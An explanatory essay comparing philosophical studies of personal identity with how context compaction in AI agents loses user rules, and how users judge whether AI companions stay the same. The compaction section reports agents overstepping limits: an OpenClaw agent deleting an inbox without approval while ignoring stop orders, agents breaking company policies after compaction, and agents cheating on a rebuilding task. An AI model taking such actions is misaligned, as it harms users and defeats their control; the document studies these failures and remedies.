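Schwenkler and colleagues looked for questions that ordinary speakers would understand to be about numerical identity. They noticed that we usually express it without the word "same", by using one name or pronoun for someone throughout a story. When Reid writes that *he* was flogged as a boy and that *he* later became a general, the repeated pronoun implies that the boy and the general are one man. So the researchers asked participants how many people a story described, and whether the man at the end had the biography of the man at the beginning.

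They first reran Tobia's story about Gage, with 268 people in the analysis. Answers to the question about Art and Bart again differed depending on whether Gage turned cruel (3.32) or kind (2.65). But when participants counted the people in the story other than Art, Bart and the doctors, 92.0% of those who read that he turned cruel and 93.1% of those who read that he turned kind counted one person. Both groups also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had started out with the opposite character and that the accident had changed him.

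For the transplant story, they removed wording that gave the answer away. Saying that the recipient lost his memories would imply that he existed before the transplant, so the new version says that he "has no memories". The analysis included 171 people. The first two rows of the table use a scale from 1 to 7, where lower scores mean stronger agreement.

| Question | Unchanged | No memories | No conscience |
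|---|---|---|---|
| He is still Jim | 1.93 | 2.73 | 3.22 |
| He was born in Chicago | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Share who counted one person | 86.0% | 90.9% | 93.2% |

The answers to "still Jim" followed the familiar order, although the gap of 0.29 standard deviations between memory and conscience was not reliable. The other answers did not follow that order. Only 4 of the 59 people who read about the man without a conscience counted two people, compared with 8 of the 57 who read about the unchanged patient. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that people think a second person appears when someone loses his conscience.

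A weakness of these questions is that participants could answer them by thinking about bodies. The same body enters and leaves the operating theatre, and its birthplace doesn't change. De Freitas and colleagues could say that having the same body is just the superficial identity they had set aside. Counting people may also be an insensitive measure, since about nine in ten participants gave the same answer whatever had happened to Jim. To rule out insensitivity, researchers need a story in which people do think that one individual has replaced another.

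Finlay and Starmans tested this in 2022, in four experiments with 2,446 participants. They used simple examples about objects to illustrate the two meanings of "same", numerical identity (being one individual) and similarity, and then asked which meaning applied when a person changed. In the first two experiments, they found that the judgments reported in earlier research were best understood as judgments of similarity. In the other two, they described someone whose entire brain or soul had been replaced with another person's, and most participants said that numerical identity had changed. The method can therefore detect when people think the individual has changed, which makes the results of the first two experiments much more convincing.

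In one of these stories, from De Freitas and Rips's *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (2024), doctors use tissue from a dead donor to repair the damaged brain of a man called Tom. Most participants thought that Tom's identity had changed if all of the tissue came from the donor, but not if three-quarters of it did. Losing that much of his brain would presumably mean losing many of his memories and much of his character. Even when a person's whole brain had been replaced with someone else's, a substantial minority of participants denied that identity had changed, perhaps because the body was still the same.

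A later study by Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger used the Lithuanian phrases to test moral change and got the same result. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, an announcement from an ethics centre at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, the study found that people who call a morally altered person dramatically different mean that his qualities have been transformed but he is numerically the same individual. Nichols and Strohminger ran the original transplant and caregiver studies, so they had more reason than most to hope for the opposite result.

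Lithuanian speakers might think about identity slightly differently from Americans, and a lesson about objects might lead people to treat persons as objects. Neither problem affects the count of people in Schwenkler's stories, which has the separate problem about bodies. It is unlikely that three different flaws all produced the same wrong answer.

### Whom would you save?

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. You owe your mother things you don't owe a stranger, and you still owe them after she dyes her hair or changes jobs, because she is still your mother. Everett and colleagues reasoned that if people think losing her conscience would turn her into someone else, they should feel less bound to her afterwards, but if they think she would only be very different, they should feel just as bound.

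In their story, a mad scientist swapped the brains, and the "partner" could be a parent, a friend or anyone else close to the participant. In some versions both patients also lost their memories or their moral conscience, and in another nothing changed except the swap. In the first study, with 290 people, both patients were dying and there was only enough medicine for one. In the second, with 288, the participant could take one patient home and become that patient's full-time carer.

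| Answer | No further change | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: neither patient is my partner | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| First study: I would save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Second study: neither patient is my partner | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Second study: I would care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The first study looks like good evidence for the moral self. Losing a conscience more than doubled the share of people who said that neither patient was their partner, and more than tripled the share who would save neither. (If the three groups were of about equal size, the 8-point gap between losing memories and losing a conscience could easily be chance. The researchers' rating scales separated the two more clearly.)

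But the answers about memory don't fit the reasoning behind the test. When both patients had lost their memories, 32% of participants said neither was their partner, but only 5% would save neither. Most of those who thought their partner was gone must still have given the medicine to one of the patients.

We should expect that, because people have duties to strangers too. If your partner has ceased to exist, both patients in the hospital are strangers to you, and there is enough medicine for one. You might not care which one gets it, but that is no reason to let both die. So a loss of identity doesn't explain why 23% of participants would save neither of the patients without a conscience. Their choice makes more sense if they thought such people were dangerous or that their lives were worth less.

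The story encourages that reaction. Both patients no longer care about the people they used to care about, and neither shows any emotion when the scientist threatens to torture them. A participant who imagines her husband like this imagines that he has lost his love for her as well as his conscience. She could want nothing more to do with him and still know who he is.

In the second study, answers about identity did not differ reliably among the three versions, but participants were still twice as likely to refuse to care for either patient when both had lost their conscience as when nothing further had changed. Willingness to care can apparently fall without a measurable change in judgments of identity. The researchers say they don't know why the first study's identity result did not replicate, since the two studies used almost the same questions.

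The premise that similarity alone can't affect duties is also doubtful. Knobe cites a study by Mott in which people were less inclined to punish someone for an old offence if she had changed a lot since then, and he attributes this to dissimilarity alone. Everett and colleagues mention legal time limits on prosecution as a sign that the two kinds of identity are hard to separate. But someone can think the courts shouldn't prosecute an old man for a burglary he committed at 19 without believing that he is a new individual.

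Knobe describes another test of practical consequences, by Earp, Latham and Tobia. Robin signs a document refusing resuscitation if she is ever in a certain medical condition. Dementia later takes away either her good moral traits or her bad ones, and then pneumonia puts her in that condition. Participants were no less inclined to think that doctors should follow the document when Robin had lost her good traits than when she had lost her bad ones. If they had believed that the earlier Robin no longer existed, they should have given her document less weight. This is a single result, and people might respect a signed document for other reasons, but it goes against the idea that moral decline ends someone's identity in any sense that matters for medical decisions.

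### Failing to be Phineas

People say that Phineas isn't Phineas after he turns cruel, but Knobe points out that nobody would expect a bank to refuse him his own money on those grounds. He argues that a person's name can work as a dual character concept, which has two separate tests for whether it applies. For example, a physics professor who runs experiments and publishes papers, but ignores all the evidence against her favourite theory, is a scientist in one sense. People also agree that she is ultimately not a scientist at all, because she doesn't care about what science is for. They don't accept a similar pair of statements about a second cousin, since there is nothing a second cousin has to live up to.

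The second test concerns what Knobe calls characteristic values, or what a thing "is really all about". Living up to these values is different from being similar, because someone could live up to Phineas's values better than Phineas does, but nothing could be more similar to Phineas than Phineas himself. Together with the belief in a good true self, this explains why it matters whether a person changes for better or worse, even if the same individual still exists. A kind man who turns cruel is failing to live up to his characteristic values, while a cruel man who turns kind may be starting to live up to his.

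A similar pattern appears in judgments about things other than people. Knobe describes a study in which a revision removed either all the good parts or all the bad parts of a physics paper called "Atom Dynamics". Removing the good parts made people readier to deny that the result was still truly the same paper than removing the bad parts did. The researchers found the same for a university, a nation, a conference and a rock band. Beliefs about human moral character can hardly explain the result for a physics paper.

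To test the theory on Gage, Knobe asked 205 people how far they agreed that there is a sense in which the man after the accident is clearly still Phineas, but that ultimately he is not truly Phineas at all. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.5 when he had turned cruel and 4.6 when he had turned kind. In Tobia's study, people had leaned towards saying that the cruel man was the same person, but they seem to prefer not having to choose between the two answers.

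The evidence for this theory is limited. Participants gave one rating to a statement that makes two claims, so we can't tell what they thought of each. The wording is also slightly leading, because it includes what participants would "have to say" if they thought about it. Knobe did not ask about someone who had lost his memory.

That comparison would be worth making, because the theory suggests a mundane reason why moral change affects these judgments more than memory loss does. If "he's not really Jim" is mainly a complaint that a man has betrayed what he stood for, it suits cruelty much better than amnesia, since forgetting the past doesn't betray one's values. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schwenkler's participants were also significantly less willing to say "still Jim" of the man without memories than of the unchanged patient. People probably use these phrases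 for several purposes, and their choice depends partly on how much someone has changed.

### Continuity by degrees

Urminsky and Bartels offer a different middle position. They treat whether someone persists or ceases to exist as a question of numerical identity, and separate it from how ordinary people think about change. They study *personal continuity*, people's sense of how connected someone remains to an earlier or later self, which comes in degrees, much like Parfit's connectedness. A woman may feel closely connected to herself next year and only loosely connected to herself at 80, without thinking she will cease to exist in between. Molouki and Bartels similarly distinguish their work from research on how we decide whether a skunk is the same individual we saw before.

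Personal continuity also fits the rating scales psychologists use. Numerical identity is normally all-or-nothing, so if the question were about that, a participant who marks 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 would have to mean that she isn't sure whether the person still exists. The more natural reading is that she thinks the person has changed a good deal.

There is independent evidence that people act on this sense of continuity. Knobe cites experiments by Bartels and colleagues in which people cared less about the welfare of their future selves if they expected to change a lot psychologically. These people surely didn't think their future selves would be different individuals. Relationships seem to depend on continuity as well. Participants in the first brain-swap study expected their relationship to change most if their partner lost his conscience, although in the second study the difference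 between losing a conscience and losing memories was not significant.

This distinction also makes the caregiver study easier to understand. *Withering Minds*, a paper on identity in dementia, warns against separating the two kinds of identity too sharply. It finds an ethically charged difference between a patient's child saying "my father is no longer the same person" and saying "that is no longer my father". Yet a daughter who says the second may still visit every Sunday and sign the hospital's forms as his next of kin. She has lost something real, and telling her that he is numerically identical to her father would miss what she means.

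The ratings of Jim and of real patients are therefore weak evidence about numerical identity. When researchers have asked about it directly, most people have said that someone who loses his conscience is still the same individual. The ratings are better evidence about continuity. They suggest that, on average, people feel less connected to someone after a loss of character than after a loss of memory, and that this affects how they get along with him.

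### Why agreement would not settle it

Even if nearly everyone agreed about Jim, their answers would not settle what identity consists in. *The moral self and moral duties* makes no claim about that question, and allows that people may be mistaken about both identity and their duties.

Most people can hold an impossible view about identity. De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Weaver and Turri in which a machine copies a man called Derek and beams him to two planets at once. One copy hugs his mother on Mars while the other hugs his wife on Venus, and 70% of participants said that Derek hugged both women. Since identity is transitive, that would make the two copies one person, even though they can live apart and think different thoughts. Similarity isn't transitive, since A can resemble B and B can resemble C when A and C have little in common.

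De Freitas and Rips found that people's answers became more consistent once they understood the practical commitments involved, such as whether both copies could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. People may therefore have a coherent idea of identity that a vague question doesn't bring out. Tierney and colleagues suggest instead that people may have more than one notion of the self. If so, a survey may show which notion a story calls to mind, but not which one we should use to decide whether somebody has survived.

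People also disagree with one another, as they did about the replaced brain. Urminsky and Bartels note that physical, biological, social and psychological criteria can lead to radically different definitions of numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone erases Charlie's memories and replaces them with accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, who is long dead. The man who wakes up could be Fawkes brought back to life, or he could be Charlie with new memories. A poll could show which answer is more popular, but to find out which is correct we would need a principle about whether memory or the body counts for more, and a reason to accept it.

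Ordinary judgments still have some weight. Locke relied on them when he said everyone could see that the man in the cobbler's body was the prince, and researchers can check claims like that. A philosopher who thinks that Jim dies when he loses his conscience could be right, given a good enough argument, but would have to explain why about nine in ten readers see only one man in the story.

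## What context compaction keeps and what it drops

Compaction shortens the record of events, the facts about the work and the user's rules all at once. Readers of Jim's story could assume that he was unchanged "aside from this", but we can't assume the same of an agent after compaction. What the agent retains depends partly on the summary and partly on what the software stores elsewhere.

### From a full context to a summary

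Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters. Compaction usually starts when the count passes a threshold. OpenAI lets developers choose the threshold and uses 200,000 tokens in its examples. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a threshold of 750,000 tokens for a model that can read a million, according to its documentation, *Compaction*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compacts automatically as the context fills up, but users can start it earlier and tell the model what to focus on.

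Before compaction, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files, which stay on disk. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a similar warning in Inspect, a model-testing tool made by the UK AI Security Institute.

The software then decides which part of the conversation to summarise. OpenClaw keeps recent messages word for word and summarises the older ones. Anthropic lets developers choose between this approach and summarising everything (*Compaction overview*). It also offers a setting that deletes the oldest tool results, such as file contents, instead of summarising them, and leaves a placeholder for each (*Context editing*).

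The model that writes the summary may not receive the whole conversation, because OpenClaw limits the model's input to 160,000 characters. If the older history is longer than that, OpenClaw gives half of the space to the newest messages in that history and a quarter to the user's earlier messages, each cut to 2,000 characters. The rest goes to the oldest messages and to samples from what remains. A rule in the omitted text can't reach the summary unless an earlier summary already contains it.

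The agent's own model usually writes the summary, though developers can assign the job to a cheaper one. Inspect's default prompt calls for the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A rule like "ask before deleting" fits only under "context to preserve". OpenAI encrypts its compacted text, so users can't read it to check that a rule is still there.

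Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries of conversations of about 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times shorter than the originals, leaving only a few hundred tokens.

A summary that short can't preserve everything. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on managing very long contexts, points out that when compaction loses information, two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose the user said "ask before deleting" in one history but not in the other, and both are compacted to "Sorting old newsletters, 200 messages left." No model, however capable, could tell from that summary whether the user gave the rule.

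### What comes back afterwards

Before the agent continues, the software adds text that it stores outside the conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves the system prompt (standing text that comes before every conversation) unchanged and reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved memory from disk. It also rereads up to five files that the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location.

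A developer can attach a rule to one part of a project, so that Claude Code loads it only when the agent opens a matching file. Compaction removes the rule, and it doesn't return until the agent opens a matching file again. Anthropic advises moving a rule to the main instruction file if it has to persist.

The model then reads the system prompt, the reloaded files, the summary and any recent messages, and continues working. In OpenClaw, the full conversation stays on disk, but the agent has to look up anything it is missing. Each later compaction starts where the previous one ended, so it doesn't restore older messages. If a summary takes too long and OpenClaw has no earlier one to reuse, it can continue without a summary, noting only how many older messages it removed.

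Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether agents do better with a saved copy of their context. Before each compaction, the researchers' software wrote the whole context to a file, and the summary included the file's location. On a test of replicating research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the file as without it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with the file, at about 0.24 instead of 0.38. Saving the context therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will use it well.

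The table shows what an agent can recover if the summary omits it. The details vary from one agent to another.

| Content | Where else it may be | Can the agent recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event log: messages, commands and tool results | A transcript on disk, in agents such as OpenClaw | Yes, if it can search the transcript and does so |
| Facts and decisions about the task | Project files and saved notes | Often, though a file may show a decision without the reason for it |
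| Standing instructions | The system prompt or an instruction file, if someone put them there | Yes, from those places; a rule typed in the conversation may be only in the transcript |
| Persona text | The system prompt or a persona file | Yes, because the software reloads it |
| History with the user | Memory files and the transcript | Mainly the parts that the agent saved to memory |
| Reasons for earlier refusals or promises | Usually only the transcript | Rarely, because the agent may have no sign that anything is missing |

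### Dispositions and commitments

Compaction leaves an agent's general dispositions, such as politeness or caution with private data, mostly intact because they come mainly from its weights and from instructions that the software reloads. OpenClaw users, for example, can describe the agent's persona in a file called SOUL.md. According to Claw Times, an unofficial guide, OpenClaw loads this file into the system prompt at the start of every session. The file isn't tied to any particular conversation, or even to OpenClaw, since Nous Research provides a script that copies a user's SOUL.md and memories from OpenClaw to its own agent, Hermes.

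A commitment that an agent makes during a session may exist only in its context. Suppose an agent promises a user that it will check with her before publishing anything. The promise isn't stored in its weights, so if the compaction summary omits it, the agent could publish without asking, even if it is as reliable as ever. Anna could let Ruth's son down in the same way, because she had forgotten her promise.

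*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how much agents depend on rules in their context, using nine rules and seven models, each from a different family. In every episode with a rule, the agent read the rule, worked through unrelated tasks, and then received a request that it couldn't carry out without breaking the rule. With the full conversation in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. Without any rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

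The 30% figure comes from 189 of the main experiment's 1,323 episodes, which covered seven conditions. Each model had only 27 of those 189 episodes. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 each broke rules in 59% of episodes. A second experiment with more episodes for each of five models found a similar effect, an increase of 37 percentage points (95% interval 31 to 43).

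Five of the rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit of $100. Compaction increased violations of these by 50 points. The other four prohibited things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 points. Chen attributes the difference to training. That makes sense, because a model can learn in training to avoid revealing private data, but not what one company's spending limit is.

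The effect of compaction also depended on where the agent found the policy. In a test with three of the models, compaction caused no additional violations when company policies were in the system message, which the software preserved. When the same policies came from the user during the conversation, violations rose by 50 points.

To find out whether the missing rule was responsible for the violations, Chen had three other models judge by majority vote whether each of 81 summaries kept the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary left it out. Eighteen episodes are too few to show that violations never happen when the rule survives. Changing the summary directly gives better evidence of the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored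 to the same summary.

GLM-5.1 also behaved differently depending on which model had written its summary, even though its weights were the same. It broke the rule in 1 of 15 episodes when working from its own summaries and in 8 of 15 when working from DeepSeek's.

These results come from deliberately short summaries. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88% of summaries kept the rule and the agents broke it in 7% of episodes. With 15 words, 23% of summaries kept it and violations rose to 28%. But agents on long tasks compact their context more than once, and in another test violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

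### Emails deleted without approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes the agent rapidly deleting the inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The post doesn't include the summary, so readers can't check this. Compaction also may not explain everything. Screenshots show that Yue sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while the agent kept issuing commands. An earlier compaction couldn't have removed those orders, though they may not have reached the model while it was busy.

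Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 460 emails. They instructed the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to, and compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens. They then prompted the agent to continue with a scripted message such as "Keep going", but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted at least one email after compaction in 30 of them.

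The summary had dropped the user's rule in 28 of those 30 sessions. The rule survived in 25 of the 100 sessions overall, so the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

Comparing the agent's behavior before and after compaction isn't quite fair, since after compaction it had read more of the inbox and was closer to finishing. Wang and colleagues also ran a better comparison, restarting from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeating the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent then deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. The missing rule therefore accounts for more than half of the sessions with deletions. In the other 13, the agent deleted emails even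 though it had just read the rule.

The researchers then placed 15 different rules in long conversations of three kinds. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules. The share ranged from 0%, for a method that keeps only the last five turns, to 98%, for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. The methods usually kept rules near the end of a conversation more often than rules at the beginning.

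One of the three tests was unusually hard. To make its conversations long enough, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate chats and put the rule in the first message. A model could reasonably treat a rule from the first chat as no longer in force by the last. But rules also disappeared from more natural material. Wang and colleagues collected 126 rules from people's reports of real software problems, and no method kept more than 29% of them.

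### Rules that files don't record

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on long programming and research tasks and found that frequent compaction often did little harm to scores. GPT-5.4 did about as well when the software compacted at 160,000 tokens (at least 15 compactions in an average run) as when it compacted at 380,000 (no more than about two). Agents on these tasks save their work in files, so they can reread much of what the summary leaves out.

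The rules had no such backup. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch, and its instructions banned copying the original, building on its code and using the internet. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models had been explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

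Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. They found 269 instructions from before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what the user has banned. An agent may be able to work out a missing feature request from the project's files, but those files are unlikely to show what the user told it not to touch.

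The 81% here and the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests aren't directly comparable. More than a third of the 269 instructions here described features to build, which summaries usually keep, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only rules about how to carry out a task. The conversations and models also differed.

Salle and colleagues counted which instructions disappeared from the summaries of real sessions, but didn't measure whether the agents then disobeyed them. In the rebuilding task, cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why it started. The results may also be out of date, because none of the three studies tested models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's documentation now uses in some examples. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries.

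### Storing rules separately

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues and Chen both stored the rules separately and added them back after every compaction. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small language model reads each user message, picks out any instruction that should last, and adds it to a list. The software puts this list after the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of conversation.

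To test whether models followed the rules, Wang and colleagues also asked them to choose between two responses, one of which broke a rule. Models chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

Chen kept the exact wording of each rule, which took about 47 tokens, and violations after ordinary compaction fell from 30% to zero. The agents also completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, so they hadn't become too cautious. But Chen's method only works for rules that can be quoted, so it can't protect an understanding that the user and the agent never put into words. Wang and colleagues' list takes rules only from the user's messages, so it would miss a promise that the agent made on its own initiative.

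Users can do something similar by hand. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer's site, recommends putting lasting rules in files instead of the conversation, but warns that written instructions don't enforce anything. For safety, it recommends permission checks and limits on the agent's tools. Claude Code's hooks, small programs that run at set points in the agent's work, can help because they run outside the context. If the software blocks the agent from deleting an email without the user's approval, the email is safe even if the summary omits the rule.

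## How people judge whether an AI system is still the same

An agent can keep every rule after compaction and still seem like a different agent to the person who works with it. Researchers have to ask users to find out whether it does, and so far they have mostly asked about companion chatbots designed for friendship or romance, rather than agents that sort email or write code.

### The Replika update

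Replika is a companion app with more than two million active users, about half of whom treat their chatbot as a romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Chatbots that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

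De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so the negative share is a better measure, and it rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers then surveyed 145 users about two months after the update. The more strongly users agreed that their Replika was no longer the same, the more they said they had mourned the original. One user wrote that their Replika had been "basically lobotomized", and another that theirs had seemed to have a higher IQ before the update.

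These comments show how hard it is to learn from a real update. The company had removed one feature, but users also described a companion that had become colder, duller and less coherent, and we can't tell which of these changes made it seem like a different companion. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited it from Replika's Reddit communities, 88% of participants saw their Replika as a partner, and 81% had already restored the old version.

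### Imagined updates

To isolate particular changes, De Freitas and colleagues asked users of companion apps to imagine an update. In two of the experiments, some participants read that their companion had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and turned cold. They also read that, "aside from this", it thought and acted as before, the same clause that Strohminger and Nichols had used for Jim. Other participants read that nothing had changed.

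The first experiment, with 340 companion users in the analysis, also varied whether participants imagined having a free account or a lifetime subscription. The second, with 320, varied whether the company let users go back to the original companion. The table gives average ratings of mourning on a 100-point scale.

| Condition | Companion unchanged | Companion turned cold |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | 8.3 | 44.9 |
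| Lifetime subscription | 16.0 | 58.7 |
| No option to go back | 8.5 | 50.6 |
| Option to go back | 16.2 | 39.0 |

Coldness had by far the largest effect. Being able to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, but even with that option, participants rated the loss of identity at 70.1 if the companion turned cold and 23.0 if it stayed the same.

The identity rating combined two statements: that the companion would not be the same one, and that the participant would feel the original had ceased to exist. De Freitas and colleagues added the second to make sure that people weren't merely agreeing that something had changed. It is more direct than asking whether someone is "still Jim", but it is about what people would feel, and participants gave very similar answers to both statements. They may have thought that the original was gone, or they may have treated both statements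 as ways of saying that the companion was now very different. So the dispute over similarity and numerical identity in the human studies applies here too.

The third experiment tested improvements to the companion. In one version, the companion became better at language, so it could stay on topic and understand the context behind the user's emotional expressions. In another, it could talk to thousands more users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. The analysis included 302 companion users.

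| Update | Loss of identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| More users and more lovers | 57.2 | 40.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people's judgments depend on whether they think a change harms the relationship, much as Heiphetz and colleagues had proposed for humans. This explanation fits the mourning scores better than the identity scores. Better language raised the identity score by 27 points, more than two-thirds of the 39-point rise that the 600 rivals produced, but raised mourning by less than 8 points. People can apparently think that a companion is no longer the same without missing the old one much.

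The comparison is confounded because a companion that understands your feelings better has surely changed its relationship with you. People may also have seen one update as a larger change than the other, regardless of its effect on the relationship.

In a further study, the loss of erotic roleplay and a turn to coldness disrupted identity more than the loss of facial expressions. This supports the researchers' claim that people treat some features of an AI companion as deeper than others, as they do with humans, but it doesn't show that people rank the features in the same order for both. Coldness might count as a lack of compassion, and loving 600 other people as disloyalty, but no companion in these experiments became dishonest or cruel. None lost its memory, so the experiments did not compare memory loss with moral change.

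### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. After protests, it made the older model available again, and later scheduled its final retirement for February 13, 2026.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, read 150 posts in Japanese and English from the first two days. Users often called GPT-4o a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Japanese posts were mostly about loss, while English posts contained more anger, criticism and jokes. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes Huiqian Lai's larger study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, which found people grieving for the model as they would for a dead friend. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* mentions users who reported crying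 and losing their appetite.

People who join a campaign to save a model are more attached to it than most, so these studies can't show how common such grief was. Larger studies have the same limitation. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, summarises a 2026 paper in which the Replika researchers analysed 54,861 posts about the Replika and GPT-5 updates and surveyed 1,452 people. After both updates, users wrote more about loss and made more demands to restore the old version. Ru also describes a study by Do and colleagues of 30 disruptions to companion services, which found that language about anxiety, stress and suicide immediately increased in Reddit communities.

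Replacing a model is almost the reverse of compaction, because the weights change but the user's old conversations and saved memories can stay in the account. The reaction to GPT-5 is therefore evidence that keeping the record isn't always enough to make an AI system seem the same. Some users could even copy their companion's memories and quirks to another company's model, but they still said that nothing compared to GPT-4o. The reaction doesn't show that people would hardly notice if the model stayed and the record disappeared, because people may need both to see the system as the same.

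Real updates offer few chances to study memory loss by itself. One Replika user found after an update that her companion's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status had all changed at once, so we can't infer from her grief how much the change in memory mattered.

It isn't always clear what users think has to stay the same. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) describe how people experience the end of a relationship with an AI companion, including grief comparable to that for a human. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum user's summary of their paper, some users distinguish the companion from the model that runs it, so after an update the companion may seem trapped or replaced. Such a user could say that the model is new but the companion is the same, and their answer to a question about "your AI" wouldn't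 show which of the two they meant.

### Memories that mark out one agent

Ru describes one experiment that did vary an artificial agent's memory. In 2013, Aylett and colleagues had people interact with an agent that moved between different bodies. Whether it remembered earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but memory didn't give them a strong sense that it was the same agent. As Ru points out, this was a short task. The participants had little history with the agent to lose, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has worked with an agent for a year.

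Ru proposes a framework for robots and other embodied AI systems that live with people for a long time. It suggests that users recognise a particular agent by three kinds of information: its body and voice, its usual behaviour, and its history with them. The "identity diagnosticity" of a piece of information is how much its loss would change a user's judgment about whether this is the same agent. Losing one important memory could therefore matter more than losing a hundred trivial ones.

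On this view, software that compresses an agent's memory should select memories based on whether they help the user recognise the agent, as well as whether they help with the task. Ru gives the example of compressing a shared experience to "the user likes to be comforted", which keeps a useful fact but loses how the user and the robot developed their own way of doing this. Ru also expects the importance of each feature to depend on the relationship. Someone who works with an agent might rely more on its goals, its working style and their shared projects, while someone with a robot pet might care more about how it greets them.

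Ru has not tested this proposal. Some of it is plausible given the human evidence, since memories of time with one's parents scored far above memories of commuting in the pill study. But developers can't use the definition of diagnosticity to choose which memories to keep, because we know that a memory is diagnostic only after we have removed it, or something like it, and seen people's judgments change. The framework does make a testable prediction. If two changes leave an agent equally similar overall to what it was, and users are equally familiar with the agent and attached to it, the change that removes highly diagnostic information should do more to make it seem like a different agent.

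In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) sets a stricter standard for continuity. A chatbot must keep its important memories, its goals, its corrections of its own errors, its style and opinions, and its role, and keeping one cannot make up for losing another. A chatbot fails if a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and it ignores the allergy when planning meals in the fifth. Ru, by contrast, expects that a familiar manner and shared history could partly compensate for a changed voice. Natangelo defines what continuity requires but did not measure whether users would agree that the forgetful chatbot was a different one.

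### What agents write about themselves

Some agents have written about compaction and memory on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) examined about 2.1 million posts and comments from the site's first twelve days. An agent called eudaemon_0 described itself as "a new process wearing a dead process's memories like a hand-me-down jacket". Ronin titled a post "Every summary is a funeral", and S1nth wrote that continuity is "in the doing, not the being".

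These remarks are not reliable testimony about what compaction is like for an agent, partly because people could pose as agents on Moltbook. Lewis therefore concentrated on accounts that posted too fast for a human, such as eudaemon_0, which sometimes published two long comments within a thousandth of a second. That speed is good evidence that a program did the posting, but an owner can still tell a program what to write about or write the file that gives it its personality.

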